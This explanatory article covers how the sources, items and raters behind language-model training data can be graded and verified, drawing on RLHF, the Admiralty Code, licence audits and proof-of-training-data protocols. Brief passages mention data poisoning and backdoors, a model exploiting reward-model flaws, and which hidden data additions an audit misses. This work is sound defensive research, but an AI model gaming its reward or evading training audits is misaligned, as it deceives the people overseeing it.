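# Grading the provenance and reliability of training data and of the people who give feedback

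## What is being graded, and why does it matter?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Most come from strangers to the model's developers, including people who write web pages, compile public datasets or are paid to judge the model's answers. A good deal of the text now comes from other models. Grading training data means recording where an example came from and estimating how far anyone should rely on it, so that developers can take the estimate into account when they train a model. The Admiralty Code, an older system from military intelligence, similarly gives one mark to an informant and a separate mark to the report.

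Developers heavily filter the examples for the later stages of training and sometimes check them by hand, but there is too much web text to verify all of it, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz observe in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). Outsiders can rarely help because the largest developers keep the origins of their data secret, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues complain in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). A false statement that gets through may reappear in the model's answers, and someone may have planted it for that purpose, which is called data poisoning.

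### How data reach a model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current collection of 22 trillion tokens, which the team used to train four of its six open models. Language models generated about 10 trillion of these tokens, which are called synthetic. The rest came from web crawls, public collections of code and mathematics, and text in 17 languages.

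A model fresh from pretraining can only continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such a model treats an instruction as a passage to complete. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of requests and good answers. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact may have no single right answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

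That is where preference data come in. A rater (a person who labels data or judges model outputs) sees two answers to the same request and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers turn many such choices into a score that the model can learn to raise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual mathematics. It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

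P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is a hidden score for the quality of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

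Nobody can observe r, so developers estimate it with a second network, the reward model. They typically take a pretrained language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train the network to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned starting point, since otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

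Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. The trick is that the objective just described (a high score, minus a penalty for drifting) has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where τ is the strength of the penalty. Run this backwards, and an answer's score equals τ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both answers in a comparison share the request, so the extra term cancels, leaving

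P(A preferred to B) = σ(τ [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. Developers can now fit the language model to the comparisons directly. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on 478,000 preference pairs, some of them from public collections that other groups had assembled.

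Judgments can come from paid raters, unpaid people or software, and any of them can be wrong. *From Tokens To Agents* lists upvotes on the discussion site Reddit and judgments by other AI models as other sources of preference data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, automatic verifiers score the outcome of each task during reinforcement learning.

### Four things that can carry a grade

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, and what happened to it before training. Hohensinner and colleagues use the word only for origins and use "lineage" for later changes, but a grader needs both because a translated, shortened or machine-rewritten page may no longer reflect what its author wrote.

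Source reliability is how often a website, publisher, dataset, model or person has been right or sound in the past. Researchers can set it to an exact number in an experiment, though not for real outlets. *Taken out of context* (2023) used two invented news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and defined an outlet's reliability as the share of unattributed examples in the training set that agreed with it. The paper set one outlet's reliability at levels from 50 to 100 per cent.

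Item credibility is how likely one document, claim or comparison is to be true or sound, judged on evidence about that item. The last of the four is the feedback provider, which is either a rater or a company that recruits and manages raters. Grading a provider is like grading a source, with two complications. A company can have a good average even if a few of its raters click at random. A rater who disagrees with the others may also simply have different values, since many comparisons have no correct answer.

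These grades can differ for a single web page. Suppose a national statistics office publishes a page giving a town 54,000 inhabitants when the census counted 45,000. The page's provenance and the office's record are both impeccable, but the figure is wrong, and only evidence about the figure itself, such as the census table, will reveal the error.

A known origin does not make a source reliable either. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, recall how Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, told users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The advice apparently came from joking Reddit posts and from articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper whose publisher is publicly known. The model found those pages through a search, but they are on the same open web from which developers collect training text.

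Similarly, the credibility of a comparison is separate from the reliability of the rater who made it. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so this comparison is credible whoever made it. But it provides very little evidence of the rater's reliability, because someone who always picked the longer answer without reading either would have made the same choice. A rater with a spotless record can also submit a wrong comparison by hitting the wrong button.

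### Equal standing, and three ways to change it

None of this enters training by default. Developers pretrain models on undifferentiated text without metadata, as Ahdritz and Kleiman put it, so whatever a model learns about telling sources apart has to come mainly from superficial cues of style. The usual training objective adds up the prediction error on every token, and an error on a token from a medical textbook counts exactly as much as an error on a token from a fan-fiction site. (Long documents and much-copied ones do weigh more in total, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are right.)

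Preference training also weights all data equally. The reward model maximises an average over n comparisons, each with a weight of 1/n regardless of who made the choice. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming all raters share one preference mechanism, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

Even labels with equal weight can affect the reward model unequally. Suppose the model already gives the better of two answers an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula shows that a correct label on that pair widens the score gap with a force of only 0.12, because the model already mostly agreed. An incorrect label narrows it with a force of 0.88, so it cancels about seven correct labels on the same pair.

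Someone who holds a grade and wants to use it has three options: removing the item, weighting it, or labelling it.

Removing means setting a cut-off and discarding whatever falls below it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes classifier-based quality filtering, the common method for web text. Developers pick a small set of documents they consider good, train a classifier to distinguish these from the mass of web pages, score every page by its resemblance to the good set, and keep the top fraction. The method is blunt because discarding a page also discards any true statements on it.

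Weighting keeps the item but changes how much it counts, either by changing how often it appears in training or by multiplying its term in the training objective. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, used one quality score both to filter documents and to weight them. Raters can be weighted by adding a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of a rater picking answer A over answer B becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with a high β nearly always picks the answer with the higher hidden score. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and the comparison has no effect on the reward model. The standard formula is the case where every rater has a β of 1.

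Labelling keeps the item and adds a note about its source. In metadata conditioning, developers put the web address or a similar tag in front of each document, and the model can learn how much weight to give each tag. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a small demonstration in which researchers tagged statements with one of two random strings, one standing for a reliable source and the other for an unreliable one. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more readily when they carried the reliable source's tag. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training with such labels as a possible remedy for the credulity they measured, but they caution that existing models of this kind are small proofs of concept.

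### Writing quality, legality and popularity

Developers already remove and weight data on an enormous scale. The trouble is that the scores they use often measure something other than reliability.

Writing quality is the easiest thing to mistake for reliability. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3 (2020), using Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as its examples of good text. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups received much the same scores (p = 0.085). Samples of this size would normally reveal even a modest gap, so the filter was at best a very poor guide to which outlets got their facts right. A p-value above the usual threshold does not, however, prove that the two groups are identical.

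Newer filters also score pages partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. At a common cut-off of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the rewritten pages passed after scoring 2 or less in their original form. Automatic rewriting makes mistakes, and the researchers call their figures approximate, but scores rose in every subject area they examined with one of the filters.

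*Gaperon* is a partial exception because its criteria include factual accuracy and credible sources. But it combines these with grammar in a single mark of low, medium or high, so readers cannot tell from the mark whether a page is accurate but badly written or well written but false.

Whether a dataset may legally be used depends on permission. The "high quality" set in the rebuilt GPT-3 filter included Books3, which Gururangan and colleagues say appears to come from a torrent file of copyrighted e-books. A court ruling on the use of those books would not change how accurate they are. Likewise, a generous licence is not evidence that a dataset is correct. Hohensinner and colleagues describe an audit by Longpre and others of more than 1,800 text datasets, which drew attention to public datasets with unspecified licences. Such an audit helps a developer decide what it may use and improves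 the record of provenance, but it does not test the datasets' contents.

Popularity measures how much attention a document gets, which is only a rough guide to its reliability. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages linked in Reddit submissions with at least three upvotes. In a public replica of that set, 1 per cent of the web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with large British and American news organisations at the top. Many of those are careful publishers, so popularity and reliability do overlap. But people also upvote good jokes, and stories that spread widely online tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. When developers also use upvotes as preference data, a practice that *From Tokens To Agents* mentions, popularity affects both which documents the model learns from and which answers it is trained to prefer.

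## Why grade the source and the item separately?

The statistics office that misprinted a town's population should get a high grade for its record and a low one for that figure. Intelligence officers constantly face the same problem, because a trusted informant can be wrong and a known liar can tell the truth. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-part grade for such cases during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu later credited the idea to John Godfrey, the division's director. NATO adopted the system, which is now called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System.

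### The two scales

The code grades the source with a letter and the item with a number. The table follows the 2003 wording of NATO's standard on intelligence reports, STANAG 2511, which Valentina Dragos transcribed for an online forum.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Item credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried, trusted and dependable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: the matching information certainly has a different origin |
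| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely enough, though they may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and worth some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: unsound more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
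| E | Unreliable: past use has shown that it deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: there is nothing to compare it with |

So B2 means that a usually reliable source has reported something that is probably true. A5 means that a completely reliable source has reported something improbable, such as the misprinted population figure. E1 means that an unreliable source has reported something that other sources have confirmed.

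F and 6 mean that the grader lacks the evidence to choose a grade. Because they come last, they are easy to misread as "worse than E" and "worse than 5". A website that nobody has checked is an F, but it may turn out to deserve an A. A developer who converted the letters into scores from 5 down to 0 would therefore score every unchecked website below a source known to lie.

The standard tells graders to consider the two marks independently of each other. A source's good name shouldn't raise the number, and a surprising report shouldn't by itself lower the letter. (If the report later proves false, that does count against the source.)

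### How a reputation gets counted twice

The best argument for grading the source and the item separately comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose that a certain kind of claim is true 10 per cent of the time, and that a source judges such claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether they are true or false. If the source asserts one of these claims, the probability that it is true is only 50 per cent.

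Of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and the source would assert 90 of them. The other 900 would be false, and the source would mistakenly assert 90 of those too. Half of the 180 claims it asserts would therefore be true, so the source's assertion raises the probability that a claim is true from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

With more than one piece of evidence it is easier to work in odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

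The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For this source it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds begin at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 makes them even, which is the same 50 per cent. If a second source of the same quality checks independently and agrees, we multiply the odds by 9 again, which makes them 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

But suppose the second source copied the first. It would then have made the same assertion whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence. If the second source copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, it will agree with the first 95 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 55 per cent of the time when it is false. The ratio is then only about 1.7, which raises the probability to 63 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the second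 source were independent.

A careless item grade has the same effect as an undetected copy. A grader might know only the claim's 10 per cent starting probability and the source's good record. The grader correctly works out that the claim now has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and records this as the item's credibility. An analyst then sees the figure next to the source's high grade, mistakes the two for separate pieces of evidence, and multiplies the odds by 9 again. The analyst arrives at 90 per cent, as if there were a second witness. The right answer is still 50 per cent, because the analyst has counted the source's record twice.

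To avoid this, the item grade has to be based on everything except the source's reputation. That includes how plausible the claim was beforehand and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it.

The phrase "right 90 per cent of the time" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the share of claims a source judges correctly or the share of its reports that turn out to be true. The US Army's field manual used the second meaning, as Samet (1975) describes in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. In the example, the source judges nine claims in ten correctly, but only half of its reports are true. If the claims were as likely to be true as false, 90 per cent of its reports would be true. A record built on easy claims therefore makes a source look more reliable than it is on surprising ones. This is another reason to grade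 the item separately, because the source's letter grade can't show how unlikely a claim was before the source made it.

Separate grades are also easier to correct. If the source turns out to have invented its reports, an analyst who kept the two grades apart can replace the ratio of 9 with a ratio of 1, and the claim drops back to 10 per cent. This isn't possible if the analyst stored only "50 per cent", because the same figure might describe an unsourced claim that seemed as likely true as false from the start.

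### Do graders keep the two apart?

Early evidence suggests that people mostly don't grade the source and the item separately in practice. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of those that did, 87 per cent had a letter and a number at the same place on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and 74 per cent were graded B2.

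The large number of B2 reports does not explain this. A1 accounted for 6 per cent of the grades, but could have accounted for at most 2 per cent if the two marks had been statistically unrelated and B2 had still made up 74 per cent.

Still, graders who followed the rule would also produce many A1s and few A5s, because good sources send in more true reports and true reports are more likely to be confirmed. The match therefore doesn't prove that the graders broke the rule. The worry is that they based the number on the letter, which would count the source's reliability twice. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite Miron, Patten and Halpin's *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (1978) as evidence that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue to the item's credibility, but not the other way round.

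Item grades also seem harder to get right than source grades. Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the answers their instructors considered correct. The officers differed from the instructors about one time in seven on the source, but about half the time on the item. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to guide them to the right grade, did not help.

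Samet tested how 37 US Army captains interpreted the grades. They were near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and he tested them in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, he gave them a report's letter and asked how likely each number was, then gave them the number and asked about each letter. Ten captains answered as if the letter and number were unrelated. The other 27 expected the two to match, with a C source most likely to produce a 3. When Samet later asked whether they could judge the two independently, 24 captains said no.

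He also showed them 100 pairs of reports, each pair predicting attacks on two different camps, and asked which attack was more likely. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Asked to put a probability on each combination, they gave A5 an average of 38 per cent and E1 an average of 75 per cent. Dropping two places on the source scale counted against a report about as much as dropping one place on the item scale.

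The captains broadly agreed on the order of the combinations but disagreed on the probability that a grade stood for. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40 per cent chance that a report was true, and others took it to mean 80 per cent. Their interpretations of "possibly true" covered the same range.

The captains weren't always consistent with themselves either. A captain who picks A3 over C1 should also give A3 the higher probability. Kelly and colleagues report that when Samet compared the two tasks in this way, a third of the cases were inconsistent or ambiguous. A case was ambiguous if the captain had given both combinations the same probability. The true rate may be higher, because Samet dropped 12 of the 49 officers who had attended both sessions after some of their answers proved incoherent. The captains who remained were probably more consistent than most.

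### A5 against E1, fifty years later

Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test, first with 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and then with 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six combinations of grades, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, without any report. They rated on sliders from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

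Both marks mattered a great deal, and about equally, in both groups. A good item grade also helped more when the source was reliable. When the marks conflicted, the analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but the difference was small (d = 0.27, or about a quarter of a standard deviation; p = 0.024). This is weak evidence, because it was one of a dozen such comparisons and the public showed no significant difference.

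When the question was about trustworthiness, the order reversed. Analysts rated A5 higher and also favoured the better source in the other two conflicting pairs. The public favoured the better source in two of the three pairs. People relied on the source even though the question was how trustworthy the *information* was. A developer who asks raters whether a web page is "trustworthy" may therefore get a second grade of the website. Asking how likely the page's claims are to be true would be safer.

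Samet's captains may have favoured E1 so much more strongly because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, he attached the grades to a plausible report, whereas theirs stood alone. The wording may have mattered too. Samet's scale described a 1 as "confirmed by other sources", which implies that somebody has checked the information, while the newer scale uses the vaguer "completely credible".

The study also overturned an earlier finding. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu had reported in 2023 that analysts who made the same judgments twice changed their answers less when the two marks agreed (A1 or E5) than when they clashed (A5 or E1). If true, this would be a practical reason to avoid two-part grades, since the clashing combinations are the ones that justify having two marks.

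The problem was the 2023 scoring rule, which tended to produce smaller errors for answers near 0 or 100, the kind that A1 and E5 attract. When Kelly and colleagues used a different rule, which computes two versions of the error and keeps the larger, the advantage disappeared. Among the analysts, marks that agreed perfectly now produced the least steady answers, and partly conflicting marks such as A3 produced the steadiest. Rescoring the 2023 data gave similar results, with an average error of 0.30 for agreeing marks, 0.23 for clashing ones and 0.20 for those in between.

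The new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, so we can't conclude that agreement makes people erratic. A fairer comparison sets A5 and E1 against C3, whose marks agree but which also attracts middling answers. In the 2023 data, C3 was steadier than E1 (0.16 against 0.24), but its lead over A5 was too small to rule out chance. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

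### Vague words and a missing rule

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel had criticised the code more broadly in 2019. Their first complaint is that its words are vague, and Samet's captains illustrate the problem. A label communicates little when one reader takes it to mean 40 per cent and another takes it to mean 80. Vague words also let graders protect themselves. Irwin and Mandel suggest that B2 may be so popular because it presents a report as valuable without making the grader sound overconfident.

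They also object that a single letter hides differences between subjects. An informant inside a shipyard may be very reliable on submarines but unreliable on cabinet politics. Similarly, a medical charity can be very careful about what its website says on its own disease but careless about the history of medicine. Samet had already suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same source.

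Their third objection is that the code offers no rule for combining the marks, so analysts must decide for themselves how far to believe an A5. Samet's captains, on average, put the chance that a report was true at 86 per cent when shown an A with no number, 21 per cent when shown a 5 with no letter, and 38 per cent when shown an A5. Bayes' rule gives 62 per cent for the A5 if the letter and number are independent evidence about a claim that started at even odds. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that the choice of rule can decide whether an analyst thinks a report is more likely true than false.

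Irwin and Mandel recommend giving a numerical probability that information is accurate, and revising it when new information comes in. They also drew up questions for analysts to ask themselves routinely. In later work they suggested having several people make the judgment and pooling the results. Icard has proposed a different grid, which sorts sources into honest, imprecise and dishonest, and content into true, indeterminate and false. This at least gives each of the nine combinations a plain description, though "honest" describes a source's motive, and an honest source can still be badly informed.

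Samet went further and argued for replacing the two marks with a single probability that the report is true, because the number mark dominated people's judgments anyway and the two scales were so often correlated. He admitted that he expected formidable problems in training people to assign these probabilities accurately, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the reports given 70 per cent turn out to be true.

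Samet still wanted to keep a separate, regularly updated record of each source's reliability, partly to guide future collection and partly as a fallback when nothing else is known about a report. His single probability is reached only after all the evidence is in, so using it is far from a rejection of two-part grading.

Much of the dispute over independence comes from two meanings of the word. Samet is right that the letter and the number are not *statistically* independent, and nobody should expect them to be. To avoid double counting, the two grades only need to rest on separate evidence. A grader can achieve this by keeping the source's reputation out of the item grade, even if A sources earn far more 1s than E sources. But 24 of Samet's 37 captains thought they couldn't do this, and Kelly and colleagues also doubt that people can.

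It therefore makes sense to store the source and item grades for training data separately and combine them by a stated rule when a decision is needed. *Gaperon* uses a single quality mark, which rules this out from the start.

### Grading a web page and a rater's choice

There is no known published use of the Admiralty Code on AI training data. All the experiments above tested people reading intelligence grades, so they can't show whether two-part grades would improve a model. The following invented examples show how the code would work.

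Suppose a developer has checked 200 statements from a pet-care website and found 184 of them (92 per cent) correct, which might earn the site a B. One of its pages says that grapes are safe for dogs. According to veterinary references, grapes can poison dogs, so the claim gets a 5 and the full grade is B5. The developer can remove the claim, keep the rest of the site, and update the site's record to 184 correct out of 201. An averaged score would have made the page look like a C3, middling on both counts, and the developer might well have kept it.

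If a dozen other websites carry the same sentence about grapes, word for word, they don't change the 5 to a 1, or even a 2. The standard reserves a 1 for information that certainly has a separate origin, and identical wording suggests a common one. Popular errors spread across the web by being copied, so a grader who counted pages would give them better grades.

A rater's choice can be graded the same way. Suppose a rater has answered 100 gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed into the ordinary work, and got 55 right. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50, and the rater gets an E. (Real methods estimate a rater's errors in more detail, for example with a confusion matrix, which tabulates the answers given for each true answer.) The same rater then compares two answers about the moons of Mars and prefers the one that says there are two. Astronomy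 references confirm this, so the comparison is graded E1.

This comparison deserves a high weight whoever made it, because the references have confirmed it. The weighted Bradley-Terry formula would give it almost no weight, since a rater this poor gets a β close to zero. That makes sense when the rater's judgment is the only evidence, so the rater's β should stay low for all the comparisons that nobody has checked.

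Other comparisons don't fit the code at all. If the same rater picks the kinder of two condolence letters, no reference book can confirm the choice. The nearest grade is a 6, but even that suggests there is a right answer that somebody might one day discover. Agreement among other raters would show that the preference is common, not that it is correct.

Software can count a source's reputation twice, just as people can. Suppose a developer asks a language model to score each page's credibility, and the model can see the web address. The model may give a page a high score simply because it comes from a famous newspaper. If the developer then gives more weight to pages from famous newspapers, the reputation has counted twice, and no one can tell from the final score.

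One precaution is to hide the source's name and letter grade from whoever grades the item, although a distinctive style or a masthead in the text could still reveal the source. But the grader needs some information about origins, because deciding whether a second page confirms the first or merely copies it requires knowing where both came from.

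## How can anyone tell where training data came from?

People can look for evidence of where training data came from in the paperwork that comes with a dataset, in cryptographic fingerprints made of the files along the way, and in the finished model's behaviour.

### The paperwork

The best-known kind of paperwork is the datasheet, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed for dataset creators. The creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. Data cards, developed by researchers at Google, summarize similar information in a structured format. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has written provenance standards with fields for a dataset's issuer, collection method and permitted uses.

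These records are the dataset creator's own testimony. A dishonest creator can fill in a datasheet as completely as an honest one, so a completed datasheet doesn't prove that its answers are true. Records become much better evidence when someone else checks them.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the origins of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. It concentrated on licences, which are easy to check because creators often state their terms in a paper or code repository. The annotators gathered every licence reported for a dataset, then looked for one that the creators had attached to the data and not just to the accompanying code.

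Three sites where developers find datasets lacked most of the licence information. GitHub listed no licence for 72 per cent of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70 per cent and Hugging Face for 69 per cent. The annotators filled in roughly two-thirds of these gaps with information that existed elsewhere but had not been copied to the sites. They could find no licence for 31 per cent of the datasets.

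Some of the displayed licences were also wrong. Zewe reported in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* that about half of the datasets had information with errors, but the rate varies widely by site. Hugging Face displayed a licence for 569 datasets, and it matched the annotators' category for only 260 of them (46 per cent). The match rate was 67 per cent for GitHub and 86 per cent for Papers with Code. In more than half of Hugging Face's mismatches, the annotators could find no licence for the data. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

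Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text first came from, because repeated repackaging had often obscured its origins. Even so, the creators of 7 per cent of the datasets had not identified the web pages they used.

These results describe 2023. The Initiative extended its audit to other media in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), and researchers at Queen's University in Canada have since traced licences from datasets to models and applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) examined 1,015 datasets with permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the licence text and the creator's copyright notice stay attached. It found that 96.5 per cent of the datasets lacked the full licence text. Where a dataset had both the text and a notice, only 28 per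 cent of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 6 per cent of applications kept the notices of the models they used.

That directly measures how quickly provenance disappears, since the notice names the creator. In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. This figure is a share of chains, not of datasets, and a popular dataset appears in thousands of chains. In 90 per cent of cases where a dataset had no licence but the model trained on it did, the dataset was among the most influential tenth of unlicensed datasets. Fixing the records of a few famous datasets would therefore do a lot of good.

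One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive licence and lists 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no declared licence, and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms. Lawyers may disagree about whether a trained model counts as a derivative, but a developer who reads only the model's licence learns nothing about its training data. This model is unusually well documented, since only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

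Datasets also include data from other datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes heavy reuse among the datasets used after pretraining, with little new data. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced a group of reinforcement learning datasets to five core sources and found that later datasets had reused much of two of them without credit. A developer who trains on five such datasets may think a claim has five sources when it has only one.

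*Tracing the Roots* (2026) uses AI agents to reconstruct these family trees from documentation, starting with 83 popular datasets. The agents record whether a new dataset's creators included an old one whole, merged it with others or had a model write new examples from it. But the agents can only work with what the creators wrote down, and some wrote only that their dataset is "based on" another.

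Good records help developers choose training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's annotations to select datasets that had an open licence, had recognised public-domain sources, and contained no model-generated text.

### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If a publisher posts the hash of a dataset, anyone who downloads a copy can check that it is identical to the original.

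But an impostor can post a hash too, so publishers also use digital signatures. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever held the secret key signed exactly this file. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* lists hashes and signatures among the ways to check a document's integrity. If every later holder also signs a record of what they received, what they did to it and what they passed on, these records form a chain of custody.

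A signature proves only custody. If the statistics office that misprinted the town's population signs its web page, the signature will be valid and the figure will still be wrong. The signature protects the source grade by stopping a stranger from publishing under the office's name. It also makes clear whose record the error should count against.

Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, videos and other files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited, including any use of generative AI. A hash ties this record to the file, so tampering can be detected. But a missing credential means very little, because most files never had one and a screenshot removes it. Credentials also don't help much with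 web text if the crawler saves only the words.

### How a developer could prove what a model was trained on

A signed dataset doesn't show that any particular model was trained on it. A developer could publish a spotless dataset and secretly train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol to prevent this, which they call proof of training data. It works as follows:

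1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result. This gives a single number, the seed.
2. Publicly known formulas turn the seed into the model's starting weights (its initial internal numbers) and the order in which it will see the data. They also set aside some items that the model will never train on.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a copy, or checkpoint, at regular intervals.
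4. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and all the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
6. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the model supposedly saw just before it.
7. The auditor repeats the training between any suspicious pair of checkpoints and compares the results.

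The seed matters because a cheat could otherwise work backwards from a model they already have, choosing starting weights or inventing data that would produce it. Changing even one character of the dataset changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of training.

The sixth step relies on a discovery about memory. Choi and colleagues measure how well a model has memorised an item as follows:

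memorisation of an item = average prediction error on the items set aside − prediction error on this item

In their experiments, this score was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model saw the item, then slowly fell. So if a developer invents a checkpoint, the peak will be missing or in the wrong place. The auditor needs only about 1 per cent of the data to see this.

The researchers tested the protocol on a small GPT-2 model with 18 checkpoints. It detected a splice between two training runs, invented checkpoints meant to disguise such a splice, and missing data. Secretly added data was harder to detect, because an auditor can't test whether a model has memorised documents that nobody has disclosed. When the researchers increased the data in one segment by half, the memorisation test did not detect the change. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount,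 and repeating the training for that segment exposed the cheating.

Smaller additions can escape detection. Suppose the developer tampers with one of the 18 segments too lightly to leave a visible jump, and the auditor picks two segments at random to repeat. The auditor has only an 11 per cent chance of picking the tampered segment. If the developer had tampered with nine segments, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 76 per cent. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect small additions such as a few copyrighted books or a planted backdoor, which is an important gap for anyone worried about data poisoning.

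The protocol's new tests take an estimated 1.3 per cent, at the lowest, of the compute used in the original training, but this figure excludes the repeated training. The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, including RLHF, because the data don't exist until the model produces them.

The auditor also has to see the developer's data and weights, which most companies would refuse. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the auditor handles only hashes. No large developer is publicly known to have gone through such an audit.

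### Was this document in the training set?

Without the developer's cooperation, investigators have to infer the training data from the model itself. They can use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular document was in the training set. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't, so an unusually low prediction error on a document is a clue that the model trained on it.

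Choi and colleagues used the same clue, but they had checkpoints saved before and after the model trained on each document. An outsider usually has only the finished model, and a low error may just mean that the text is easy to predict. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested the standard methods on open models whose training data are public and found they barely beat guessing in most settings. Some apparent successes came from "unseen" documents that were newer than the training set, so the test could distinguish them by age instead of by whether the model had trained on them.

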